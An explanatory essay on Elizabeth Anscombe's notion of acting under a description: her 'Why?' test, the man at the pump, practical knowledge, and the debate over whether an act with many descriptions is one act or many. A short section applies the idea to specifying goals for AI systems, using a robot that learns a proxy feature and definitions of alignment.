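# Acting under a description: how an agent's reasons depend on how it represents its situation, and what this means for specifying goals to AI

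## What it means to act under a description

Acting under a description is an idea in the philosophy of action, developed by Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001). Whatever a person does has many true descriptions, and the person usually intends it under only a few of them.

Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, illustrates the point with a four-line conversation first published in a 1965 paper. Someone asks a man whether he means to be using that pen. The man asks what is the matter with it, hears that it is Smith's, and cries out in dismay. He means to use this pen but does not mean to use Smith's pen, although they are the same object.

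In Greek legend, Oedipus quarrels with a stranger on the road and kills him, and learns only years later that the stranger was his father, Laius. Michael Thompson uses a milder version of the story in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). Like Oedipus, a person may intentionally strike somebody and, with the same blow, unintentionally strike his father.

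The difference shows in what would make each man stop. The writer would put the pen down if he learned that it was Smith's, but not if he learned that it came from a factory in Birmingham. Oedipus had left home to avoid killing the man he believed to be his father, so learning that this stranger was his father would presumably have stopped him. A thief who had picked up the pen because it was Smith's would make the same strokes on the same paper as the writer, but being told whose pen it was would not make him stop.

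### The central claim

An act is intentional only under a description, so the same act can be intentional under one true description and not under another. Anscombe (1957) introduced the idea in *Intention*, writing, "The term 'intentional' relates to a form of description of events." A full report of an intentional act therefore has to mention a description as well as an agent and an act. "Oedipus's blow was intentional" is incomplete in roughly the way that "Paris is to the north" is. People can use the short form because the missing description is usually obvious.

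Anscombe clarified in 1979 that "under a description" goes with "intentional" and not with the act, as the blog post *Actions* (2011) explains. The phrase is easily misread as naming a peculiar object, a blow-as-struck-at-a-stranger that is somehow both the same as and different from a blow-as-struck-at-a-father. Oedipus's blow is intentional under "striking a stranger" but not under "striking his father". These are two properties, so a single blow can have one and lack the other without contradiction. If "intentional" were a plain property, like "quick", the blow would have to both have it and lack it, and the only way to avoid the contradiction would be to say that there were two blows. Anscombe thought of "under a description" as a modern form of the old philosophers' word *qua*, meaning "as". For example, the same woman may earn a salary as a judge and nothing as a school governor.

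A further description of what someone is doing is different from a further part of it. Anscombe draws this distinction in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*. If a man sawing a plank doesn't notice that his saw squeaks, he has missed part of what is going on. But if the plank is oak, sawing oak is not something he does in addition to sawing the plank. And if the plank is Smith's, he can watch every stroke of the saw and still not know that, so pointing out how carefully he was watching does not answer his plea of ignorance.

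Ignorance is the most obvious reason a true description of an action can fall outside what a person intends, but it isn't the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes giving a drug to relieve a dying patient's terrible pain. The person giving it may know that the patient will die sooner, yet intend only to relieve the pain.

Anscombe mentions two more features of intention besides the one the pen example shows. First, the description under which someone acts is often less definite than the act itself. A person can mean to put a book down on the table without meaning to put it on any particular spot, though it lands on one. Second, the description sometimes fails to match what the person does. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker says something other than what he intended to say.

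### Where the idea came from

In 1956 Anscombe publicly opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as US president. She considered him a murderer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one defence she discussed was that Truman had not really killed anybody and had merely signed a piece of paper. He did sign a piece of paper, but on Anscombe's view the same movement of the hand was also an order to kill, and he meant it as one. She concluded that Truman's defenders had not understood what kind of action he had performed, and this led her to write *Intention*.

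The origin matters because Anscombe wanted the idea at least as much to stop people from hiding behind the most harmless true description of what they had done as to excuse them. The examples of the pen and Oedipus, taken alone, suggest only the excuses. She flatly rejected the idea that a bomber could make the deaths below "accidental" by privately directing his intention at something else. By her test, an act is intentional under a description if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to the act described that way.

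*Anscombe's Intentions*, by Constantine Sandis, traces the early history of Anscombe's book *Intention*. She gave part of the material as a talk on 3 June 1957, published the book that year, and changed it in 1958 and again in 1963. Most of the changes are small, but one at the start of the sixth section is revealing. In the early versions she promises to "justify" her account of intentional action, and in 1963 she promises only to "clarify" it.

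Philosophers still dispute how much of a theory Anscombe was offering in *Intention*. Thompson calls the book the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, and over 400 journal articles on its topic appeared in the decade after it came out. Many of the philosophers writing them treated the book as a rough draft of a theory that others would have to finish. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues that this is a misreading, and that Anscombe was describing a concept people already use with ease, which she did because moral philosophers had lost sight of it. Wiseman points to Anscombe's later remark that "one and the same action may have many descriptions" is not a philosophical thesis. That seems right about the examples, since hardly anyone needs an argument to see that the man with the pen did not mean to use Smith's. Philosophers disagree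 about the further claims they base on such examples, including claims about what makes one description the intended one.

The book is mainly about action, but the word "intention" is used more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009), Kieran Setiya distinguishes intention for the future (I intend to finish by Friday), the intention with which someone acts (I am typing in order to finish), and intentional action (I am typing intentionally). The pen and the blow are examples of intentional action. In the 1965 paper, Anscombe applied the point to seeing and aiming, using the example of a hunter who shoots at what he takes for a stag.

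### The terms

A *description* is a way of characterising an act, object or situation that may be true of it. "Moving his arm" and "pumping water" can both describe what a man is doing at a pump, even if nobody says the words.

Two descriptions are *coextensive* when they are true of exactly the same things within some range of cases. *Frege's Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man whose garage holds three Bentley racing cars from the 1920s and no other car. In the example, these are the only three that Bentley ever built, so "car in my garage" and "Bentley racing car" apply to the same three cars. The match is an accident, because the garage could have held a Bugatti. The definition includes a range of cases because two descriptions may match in every case seen so far and differ in the next.

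An *opaque context* is a position in a sentence where replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can make a true sentence false. In the usual example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, but it seems false that she believes that Clark Kent can fly. Most positions are not opaque. If Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, then so does Constantinople. Likewise, any other true description of Laius can replace "his father" in "Oedipus struck his father", but adding the word "intentionally" to the sentence makes that position opaque.

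Philosophers disagree about why the replacement goes wrong, and some deny that it does. Followers of an approach that goes back to Bertrand Russell hold that Lois does believe that Clark can fly, though she would not put it in those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains that the simplest version of this approach allows free replacement of names and pointing words, but not of descriptions such as "her brother". Sally can believe that Bill is happy without believing that her brother is happy, even though Bill is her brother. "Smith's pen" and "his father" are also descriptions, so the approach is less of a threat to Anscombe's examples than it may seem.

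The terms *de dicto* and *de re* mark two readings of a sentence such as "A wants the F". On the *de dicto* reading, A wants whatever is the F. On the *de re* reading, A wants a particular thing, which is in fact the F. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ernest Sosa's example of a commanding officer who wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow but doesn't know who that is. The shortest member is Smith, and the captain may naturally tell him, "The CO wants you to go first," but this need only mean that Smith's going first would give the officer what he wants. The officer's want is *de dicto*, because if a shorter recruit arrived overnight, the recruit would go first instead.

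A *de re* report can be true even when the agent would reject its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives the example "Oedipus is seeking a member of his family", which may be true because he is seeking Jocasta, who is a relative of his, though he does not know it. A listener who took the sentence *de dicto* would expect any relative, such as a cousin, to satisfy him equally well.

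The remaining terms apply to both people and machines. A *representation* is a state of an agent or system that stands for something in a particular way. Oedipus's thought on the road represented Laius as a stranger. A *feature* is a property of inputs or situations that a system's internal states register and that its behaviour can depend on. For a spam filter, one feature might be whether an email contains the word "lottery". A *goal* is what a system's choices aim at, in whatever terms guide those choices. A chess program's goal might be checkmate or a high score on some formula for rating positions, and in many games the two would lead to the same moves.

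Some writers use "goal" more loosely. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit define a goal as "a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve", and say that organisations, governments and AI systems can have goals. This definition is convenient for predicting behaviour, but it leaves open whose description counts. An onlooker who knew the family history could have summed up Oedipus's courtship of Jocasta as an attempt to marry his mother. That summary would have fitted every step he took, but it did not guide him. The narrower definition excludes it by requiring the terms that guide the agent's choices. Neither definition requires a system to have intentions in the full sense that a person does.

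### Why it bears on machines

The designer of an AI system usually starts with a goal in words. Training adjusts the system until it does well on a set of examples, and the resulting system responds to features of its inputs. The designer's words and those features may apply to exactly the same things in training but to different things later.

Suppose a warehouse trains a robot to carry damaged boxes to a repair desk, and in training every damaged box, and no other, has red tape on it. If the robot has learned to respond to the tape, it will make no mistakes until somebody puts red tape on an undamaged box, which it will also carry to the desk.

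The man with the pen could tell his questioner at once which description he was acting under. The robot's training record can't show which description guides it, because "damaged box" and "box with red tape" apply to the same boxes in training, and a robot guided by either would have the same record. How much this matters depends on what the robot will meet afterwards. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system "practically aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour (roughly, harmful behaviour that its designers did not intend) on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. A system guided by the wrong description could meet that standard, provided that the two descriptions still apply to the same things across all those inputs. To rely on this, somebody has to predict or control what the system will come across. Carlsmith's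 stricter notion, full alignment, does not depend on such prediction or control.

Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "intent alignment", an AI system is aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Carlsmith stresses that "wants" is meant *de dicto* here, and suspects that people sometimes overlook how far this definition differs from the broader idea of an AI that shares a person's values. An assistant that meets the definition is trying to do whatever its owner wants. An assistant that aims only at tidy rooms will behave in much the same way as long as the owner wants tidy rooms. If the owner asks for the papers on the desk to be left where they are, the first assistant will try to leave them there, while the second will still aim to tidy them.

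## Anscombe's test for intentional action

Anscombe turned exchanges like the one about Smith's pen into a test, by which an act is intentional if "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies to it. Since an act has many true descriptions, the questioner has to ask about each one separately. "Why are you using this pen?" might get the answer "To write to my sister." "Why are you using Smith's pen?" would get "I didn't know I was." The act is therefore intentional under the description "using this pen" but not under "using Smith's pen."

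### The question "Why?"

Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three purposes for asking "Why?" Someone told that the cafeteria is serving french fries may want the evidence ("That's what the sign said"). Someone told that the lights went out may want the cause ("We blew a fuse"). Someone told that a man suddenly left a lecture probably wants his reason ("He needed more coffee"). Anscombe uses "Why?" in this third sense.

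Anscombe could not just explain intentional actions as those done for a reason, because "a reason for acting" is hardly easier to understand than "an intentional action". So she explains the relevant sense of the question "Why?" by sorting the answers people give to it. When an agent answers by rejecting the question, the act is not intentional under the description the questioner used.

The simplest way to reject the question "Why?" is to answer "I was not aware I was doing that." The man sawing Smith's plank would say this if asked why he was sawing Smith's plank. Another is to answer "I only noticed that I was." Speaks imagines a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She can't say she was unaware of the movement, but she knows of it only by looking, as a bystander would.

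A third rejection is "It was involuntary", but "involuntary" needs explaining as much as "intentional" does. Anscombe avoids this problem with the idea of knowledge without observation. A man usually knows whether his knee is bent without looking at it or working it out from a tingle in the knee. He can know some involuntary movements in the same way, such as the jerk his body sometimes gives as he falls asleep, but he can't know what caused the jerk in that way. Anscombe can therefore define this class of movements by what the man knows and how he knows it, without using the word "involuntary".

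A man who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" knows without observation what made him do it, but being startled was not his reason for doing it. Anscombe calls this "mental causality" and admits that it sometimes shades into having a reason, as in "I put it down because he told me to."

A person can accept the question "Why?" with several kinds of answer. He may mention something in the past that he regards as good or bad ("He killed my brother"), put the act in a certain light ("I did it out of friendship"), or mention something he hopes to bring about. The answer "I was startled" does none of these things.

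Anscombe also counts "For no particular reason" as accepting the question "Why?". A man drumming his fingers on a table might say it, though he is certainly drumming them intentionally. She compares him to someone who is asked how much money he has in his pocket and answers "None". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, finds the comparison faulty, because "None" gives the amount asked for, which is zero, while "No reason" doesn't give a reason. It corrects the questioner's assumption that there was one, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects someone who asks why you stole them.

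A defender of Anscombe could reply that the finger-drummer still has special knowledge of what he is doing, since he knows that he is drumming and that he has no further purpose. O'Brien considers this reply and answers that this knowledge would then be what marks the act as intentional, and the question "Why?" would add nothing.

That objection seems right if the question is supposed to define intentional action, but it is weaker if the question is used to tell descriptions apart. Suppose the man drumming his fingers is also keeping a colleague from her work. Asked "Why are you drumming your fingers?", he says "No reason." Asked "Why are you keeping her from her work?", he says "I didn't realise I was." He corrects the questioner both times, but only in the second answer does he deny knowing that he was doing what the question described.

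Anscombe did not think "no particular reason" made sense as an answer for every action. If a man spent a week bricking up his own front door and then said he had no particular reason, we would understand his words but not him. She also argued that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action. Speaks doubts this, because people in such a world might lack the concept and still act intentionally.

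### The man at the pump

In the book's most famous example, a man stands at a pump, moving his arm up and down. The pump supplies poisoned drinking water to a house whose occupants belong to a murderous government. The man knows all this and wants them dead. A questioner could ask him the following series of questions.

| What he is doing | His answer to "Why are you doing that?" | What makes the description true |
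|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | "I'm pumping water." | His arm is going up and down |
| Pumping water | "I'm replenishing the house's supply." | His hand is on the handle of a working pump |
| Replenishing the house's supply | "I'm poisoning the people who live there." | The pipe leads to the house |
| Poisoning the people who live there | "To get rid of this government." | The water contains poison |

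Each of the first three answers is a further description of what he is doing, so the questioner can ask why he is doing that too. Anscombe says each description is "dependent on the previous one, though independent of the following one". The man replenishes the supply by pumping, so he would not be replenishing it if he were not pumping. But he would still be replenishing it if the water were clean. Later descriptions take in more of his surroundings.

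The last description in the series gives his intention in doing what all the earlier ones describe. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can skip the middle and say that he is poisoning the people in that house. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the series to a set of Russian dolls and sums it up in the phrase "the why is the what". The reason for the narrower action is the wider action that contains it. (Anscombe thought that the man performs a single act throughout, which other philosophers dispute.)

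Many true descriptions are not in the series. If the pump creaks and wakes a neighbour, the man is waking the neighbour, but when asked why, he will say he didn't know he was doing so. The series also leaves out the muscle contractions that move his arm, because he may not know which muscles he is contracting. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, points out that agents often know what they are doing only under broad descriptions such as "raising my arm". A man who knew about the poison but said he was only earning his pay would be a harder case.

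The answers to "Why?" also extend into the future. Anscombe's four descriptions end with the poisoning. Millgram adds a fifth, changing the government, because the man understands how the deaths would change it. The man is also pumping in the hope of a utopia, but on Millgram's reading he isn't ushering one in, because he has no idea how the deaths would produce it.

An agent's idea of how his act will serve his purpose can be crude or even mistaken, as long as he believes it. But he can't give a purpose that he thinks the act won't serve. In Anscombe's example, a man cannot be going upstairs to get his camera if he knows that the camera is in the basement.

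The questions lead from the arm to the deaths, but the man's reasoning, if he wrote it out, would run in the opposite direction. He wants these people dead. They will die if they drink poisoned water, they will drink it if it reaches the house, and it will reach the house if he pumps. To pump he has to move his arm, so he moves it.

Aristotle called this practical reasoning and described it as starting from something the agent wants and ending in an action. Anscombe realised only afterwards that she had reached the same order through her questions. In a passage that McGinn quotes in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, she calls it "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

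Anscombe did not mean that people recite such steps to themselves before they act. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* gives the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg, cracking the egg to make a soufflé, and making the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. She may not have thought any of this through beforehand. The order shows in what she would say if asked, and in how each thing she is doing serves the next.

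### Practical knowledge

If asked, Vashti can say what she is doing without first looking at her hands. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge*, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing themselves.

It is easy to accept that people know the position of their own knee without looking, but much harder to accept that they can know about things outside the body this way. For example, a man may be intentionally painting a wall yellow. Anscombe resists dividing his knowledge into what he intends, which he knows without looking, and what is happening to the wall, which he learns by looking. She says that opening a window just is making certain movements with a certain result, so knowing that one is opening it has to include knowing that the result is coming about.

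Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end, the two lists may be identical. Suppose both say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did rather than in his list, so changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list would not fix it.

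Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain this contrast between mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgement by "direction of fit". The detective's list is supposed to match the purchases, while the purchases are supposed to match the shopper's list. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing resembles the shopper's list. If the man at the pump says "I'm replenishing the house's supply" while the water is leaking from a cracked pipe, his statement is false, but the fault lies in how the work is going.

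This helps explain Anscombe's most obscure claim, taken from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge comes from the things known. Schwenkler and Newstead both take her to mean a *formal cause*, Aristotle's term for whatever makes some material the kind of thing it is. She does not mean that a thought in Vashti's head pushes her hand. Certain marks on paper are a sentence because of how they are organised. In the same way, on this reading, Vashti's movements count as making a soufflé because she understands them as steps towards one. Someone cracking eggs to check whether they had gone off could make exactly the same movements.

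If this reading is correct, the agent's knowledge helps to make a description one that she acts under. Anscombe makes this point when she writes that the agent's knowledge "gives the descriptions" under which what is going on carries out an intention. Schwenkler thinks this account is incomplete, because organising movements in thought is not enough to make a soufflé. The knowledge also has to guide the work, so that Vashti notices and responds when an egg misses the bowl.

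Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, defends a strong form of the claim, in which the agent knows what is actually happening. The defence rests on Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a house purely by giving orders, without ever seeing the site or receiving a report. He needs a superhuman imagination to keep track of what has to happen next. Özaltun argues that he is still the one building the house, because his orders settle each step and give the work its structure. His knowledge comes before the house exists, so it cannot come from observing the house.

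Anscombe herself raises the problem that the workers might ignore him, which makes more modest readings of the agent's knowledge attractive. Özaltun describes several of these. Some philosophers hold that an agent knows only her intention, and others that she knows only what she is trying to do. Richard Moran has a subtler version, in which what the agent knows without observation is the description under which her act is intentional. Özaltun objects that on such readings the agent's knowledge has no clear bearing on what she brings about, and that this threatens the distinction between what she does and what merely results from her movements.

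Speaks has a different worry about any view on which the knowledge makes the act intentional. If someone asks how I can know without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator, the natural answer is that I am doing it on purpose. This suggests that the intention explains the knowledge, not the other way round.

The disagreement makes little difference to finding out which description a person acts under. Suppose again that the pipe is cracked. On the strong reading, the man at the pump does not know that he is replenishing the supply, because he isn't, while on the modest reading he still knows that he intends to. On both readings, the description "replenishing the supply" guides his pumping, and he will stop or mend the pipe when he learns about the crack.

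### Hard cases

Many philosophers have taken Anscombe to hold that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. Speaks discusses an apparent exception, in which a professor tells a student, "That is the stupidest comment I have ever heard." The professor knows that he is saying this but may not know that he is being rude, yet he seems to be rude intentionally.

Speaks doubts that a professor who is rude without realising it is rude intentionally. People can be responsible for what they ought to have realised, but wanting to hold the professor responsible tempts us to call his rudeness intentional. A professor who sets out to be rude seems guilty of something different. By Anscombe's test, too, only the second professor is rude intentionally. If someone asked "Why were you rude to her?", the oblivious professor would say that he hadn't realised he was, while the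 other could give a reason. The oblivious professor may still be to blame. According to the University of Notre Dame's introduction to Anscombe's book, to hold a person responsible for an act we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that the description in question was true of it.

Donald Davidson's 1974 example of the carbon copier is a more serious problem. A man presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He neither knows nor is confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson says that if it is, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Özaltun reports that the example was so influential that for a time philosophers largely stopped trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

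Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, sets out a reply by Michael Thompson and Will Small that depends on whether the man can try again. Usually he can. If only seven copies come out, he puts the remaining sheets back under his pen and makes three more. When he can try again, he knows that he is making ten copies, even though he doesn't know that this attempt will produce all ten. Likewise, a person can know that they are driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn.

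The same point helps with an objection that Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers even more powerful than Davidson's. The objection is that while someone is still acting, there is no fact yet about whether he will succeed, so he cannot know that he will. But "I am making ten copies" can be true before "I have made ten copies" is.

Thompson and Small concede that if the man gets only one try, he does not know he is making ten copies. They say that if all ten come out, he was lucky, like someone who wins a lottery, and so he did not make them intentionally.

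Kirley thinks they have confused luck with surprise. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. He will probably win and won't be surprised when he does, but he does not win intentionally. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous at the recital that she expects to fail, but if she gets it right, she does it intentionally because, unlike the player, she knows how to do what she does.

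She also need not know that she knows how. In another of Kirley's examples, Michelle has not practised for a long time and sits down at the piano to find out whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*. The copier may also know how without knowing that he does. This seems to describe him better than the comparison with a lottery, since he, unlike a lottery winner, could probably repeat his success.

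Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give examples of success that are even harder to attribute to luck. In the 2003 baseball season, Albert Pujols got 212 hits, or about 36 for every 100 official turns at bat, while the average player managed about 26. Shepherd and Carter argue that he got many of those hits intentionally, through years of practice and superb control. But he failed more often than he succeeded, so he could hardly have known in the middle of a swing that he was getting a hit.

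Kirley suggests that some sporting cases may not count as intentional action, because success depends on what an opponent decides to do. That would not cover all of Shepherd and Carter's examples. Beth, for instance, tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

Shepherd and Carter also describe an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock that relies less on intuitions about skill. In his example, Sisyphus washes floors with water that slowly gets dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floors and knows it, but by the end he is only pushing dirty water around. The argument assumes that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Then if Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is cleaning, he must still be cleaning a moment later, when almost nothing has changed. If he always knew when he was intentionally cleaning, he would know it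 at that later moment too. Repeating this reasoning would imply that he is still cleaning at the end, which is false. So at some point he must be cleaning intentionally without knowing it.

Together these arguments make it hard to maintain that people always know what they are intentionally doing. One response, which Speaks attributes to Kieran Setiya, is the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* in the belief that he is doing it. The copier, for example, at least believes that he is pressing on the page. But Speaks points out that this claim doesn't let us distinguish the descriptions under which an action is intentional from those under which it is not. Suppose a woman flips a light switch and so alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. She is doing something she believes she is doing, but we can't conclude from this that she flipped the switch intentionally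 and did not alert the burglar intentionally.

We can still use the question "Why?" to distinguish intentional actions from unintentional ones. If asked why he is making ten copies, the copier might say that the committee has ten members. He may add that he isn't sure it is working, but that is very different from saying "I was not aware I was doing that." Shepherd and Carter cite a 2019 book in which Schwenkler accepts that the question can apply even when the agent's belief falls short of knowledge. Schwenkler considers such cases unusual, while Shepherd and Carter think they are very common.

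Anscombe may not have needed a rule without exceptions. In a sentence Newstead quotes, she says it is "necessarily the rare exception" for what a man does, in its more immediate descriptions, to differ from what he supposes he is doing. And if Wiseman is right that the book describes how people use a concept, a few odd cases count against it less than they would against a definition.

Self-deception is a different problem, because it can make an agent's sincere answer to the question "Why?" false. Suppose a manager writes a harsh review of a talented employee. He sincerely believes he is doing it to help her improve, but his real motive is envy. Speaks takes Anscombe's account to require that an agent know both what he is doing and why, and sees no way for the account to handle such cases.

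Anscombe counts even "I don't know why I did it" as an answer that accepts the question "Why?", so the manager's act can pass the test even if he is wrong about his reason. He is intentionally writing a harsh review. But the test cannot show whether "helping her improve" belongs in the series after "writing a harsh review", because the series comes from his own answers and he would include it.

Davidson had a general answer to this sort of problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates with an example. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells, so either desire would give him a reason to go. According to Davidson, Larry goes for the haircut if that desire, together with his belief that Gus can provide one, causes him to go.

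Philosophers who reject causal accounts can instead consider what the agent would have done if things had been different. They can ask whether Larry would have gone if Gus had run out of soda, or if Gus had stopped cutting hair. Similarly, if the manager would have written a kinder review of an equally flawed employee whom he did not envy, then he was probably not "helping her improve", however sincerely he says he was.

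## Whether an act with many descriptions is one act or many

When the envious manager writes his harsh review, he may also spoil his employee's weekend and break a promise to his own boss. It is natural to say that he does one thing, which has three true descriptions, but some philosophers say that he does three things. If they are right, the phrase "under a description" looks unnecessary, because writing the review and spoiling the weekend are different acts, and it isn't puzzling that only the first is intentional.

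### Why the descriptions never run out

Miller's *Intentions and Consequences* starts from the claim that any act has, in principle, infinitely many true descriptions. One reason is that an act's effects have further effects. When an executioner cut off the head of Charles I in 1649, he killed the king. If a student fails an exam on the subject tomorrow, the executioner will also have done something that led to a failed exam. Anscombe notes that new things can become true of an act long after it is over, just as a man can become a grandfather after his death.

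Circumstances add more descriptions. The executioner swung his axe in January, in front of a crowd. Conventions add others. The stroke was an execution because a court had sentenced the king. Comparisons add still more. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) imagines a record-time swim across the English Channel, which is fast for a swim but slow for a crossing, and which can always be compared with something else.

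### The accordion effect

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the way people stretch the description of an act to include its effects the "accordion effect". In an example of his that Davidson quotes, Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and so kills him, all with the same bodily movements. A speaker can limit the description to "Jones turned the key" or extend it to "Jones killed Smith".

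An act can be described by its consequences only if the agent is doing something intentionally. Suppose a naval officer presses a button to call the steward for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Then the officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button instead, Davidson would not count the sinking as something he did. Another person's choice can also prevent a consequence from counting as part of what the agent did. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones may have caused Clifford's death, but he did not shoot him.

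An act can also be redescribed by its setting rather than its effects. A driver who raises his arm before a turn is signalling, because the rules of the road give a raised arm that meaning, and he has signalled even if the road behind him is empty. But a man who turns on a light has alerted a prowler only if the prowler notices. The executioner's stroke can be described in both ways. It was a killing because the king died of it, and an execution because he had been sentenced to death.

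The difference affects what an agent must be ignorant of to say "I didn't know I was doing that." The agent may have failed to foresee an effect of the act or, like the man using Smith's pen, may have been wrong about the existing setting.

### One act or four

The standard example comes from a paper Davidson published in 1963. A man comes home and flips a switch, turning on the light and illuminating the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts one act with four descriptions, as Anscombe does for the man at the pump. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, calls philosophers who count this way "unifiers" and their opponents "multipliers".

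The same list of descriptions can fit one act or several. Anscombe considers a chess player who moves his hand, moves his queen, checkmates his opponent and frightens away a fly. He may do all this with one movement, or he may be playing several games at once and frighten the fly by blowing a raspberry. The unifiers' claim covers only cases in which the agent had nothing more to do, as when the executioner had cut off the king's head and needed no further action to kill him.

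Davidson drew a stronger conclusion, that moving our bodies is all we ever do and "the rest is up to nature." He reached it from Anscombe's own point about descriptions, but Lucy Campbell calls it "extremely un-Anscombean." Davidson later added a note saying that his sentence is misleading out of context. He meant that people build dams and murder one another by moving their bodies, without having to perform a second act as well.

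In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman, the best-known multiplier, counts a distinct act for each property the agent exemplifies. Flipping a switch, turning on a light, illuminating a room and alerting a prowler are four properties, so the man performed four acts. Even saying "Hello" and saying it loudly are two acts on this view.

According to Goldman, the word "by" expresses a relation between such acts. The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by turning on the light, nor did he turn on the light by turning on the light. Identity is different, since everything is identical with itself, and if one thing is identical with another, the second is identical with the first. Goldman concludes that an act can't be the same as the act by which someone does it.

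Anscombe replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that the US President and the Commander-in-Chief are two men, because the President is Commander-in-Chief by being President but is not President by being Commander-in-Chief. We use "by" here to explain how one description comes to be true of him given that another is, and we can use it the same way for an act.

Goldman's view also makes the number of acts very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who pumps water at noon while smiling. On Goldman's view, pumping water, pumping it at noon and pumping it while smiling are different properties, so the man has engaged in three pumpings. It seems obvious that his pumping and his pumping at noon are the same thing, but Goldman has to deny this. Anscombe asks how many battles took place at Waterloo in 1815, and the answer seems to be one, however many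 ways the battle can be described.

She also suspects that the multipliers are talking about something else. Suppose I throw two dice after one friend bets on a six and a five, and another bets on a six on the red die and a five on the blue one. If both win, a statistician may say that two "events" occurred, because the bets were on different outcomes, even though I threw the dice only once. On this view, Goldman's acts are like the outcomes and Anscombe's are like the throw, so both ways of counting can be correct. That seems right about much of the dispute, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks that only one of these is what people really do.

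A view between these two treats the lesser acts as parts of a larger one. Alerting the prowler would then include flipping the switch, the light coming on, and the prowler noticing it. Irving Thalberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson both defended views of this sort, and Pfeifer places them in neither camp.

### The argument from Leibniz's law

Leibniz's law is the principle that if two names or descriptions pick out the same thing, whatever is true of the thing under one name is true of it under the other. The blog post *Actions* uses it to set out an argument against the unifiers, which runs roughly as follows:

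1. If flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same act, they had all the same properties.
2. Flipping the switch was intentional.
3. Alerting the prowler was not intentional.
4. So flipping the switch had a property that alerting the prowler lacked.
5. So they were not the same act.

Anscombe accepts Leibniz's law but replies, in her 1979 paper "Under a Description", that the second and third steps are incomplete. Socrates is taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato, but he is still one person, because "taller than Theaetetus" and "taller than Plato" are different properties. "Intentional" also needs completing, so she attaches "under the description …" to that word and not to the act.

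Once the missing words are restored, the second step is that the act was intentional under "flipping the switch", and the third is that it was not intentional under "alerting the prowler". These are different properties, so the fourth step no longer follows. On the unifiers' view, the man's alerting of the prowler was intentional under "flipping the switch". That sounds odd only because people usually refer to an act by the description they are asking about.

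Davidson reached a similar view by a different argument. In a 1985 paper he argues that to say someone did something intentionally is to say how he viewed it, not to attribute a property to the act. The word works like "allegedly", which tells us what somebody has claimed, so an alleged marriage isn't a kind of marriage. Davidson admits a difficulty with this analysis. If Jason did something intentionally, it should follow that he did it, but the form of the sentence no longer guarantees this, and we have to appeal to what "intentionally" means.

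These replies show that the unifiers can keep Leibniz's law, but not that there was only one act. A multiplier could still insist that "intentional" is a complete property. Anscombe recommends testing such arguments by constructing a parallel one about people or objects. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother. If "wanted by Oedipus as a wife" were a complete property, Jocasta could not have been his mother. She was, so we already have to accept that what people want can depend on the description, and it would be surprising if what they intend did not.

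The 1979 paper also corrects a misunderstanding of the phrase "under a description". Some writers spoke of an act as "done under a description", but an act is done under every description that is true of it. Only such things as intending, knowing, wanting and explaining can hold under some true descriptions and not others. "Acting under a description" is therefore a loose way of saying that the act is intentional under that description.

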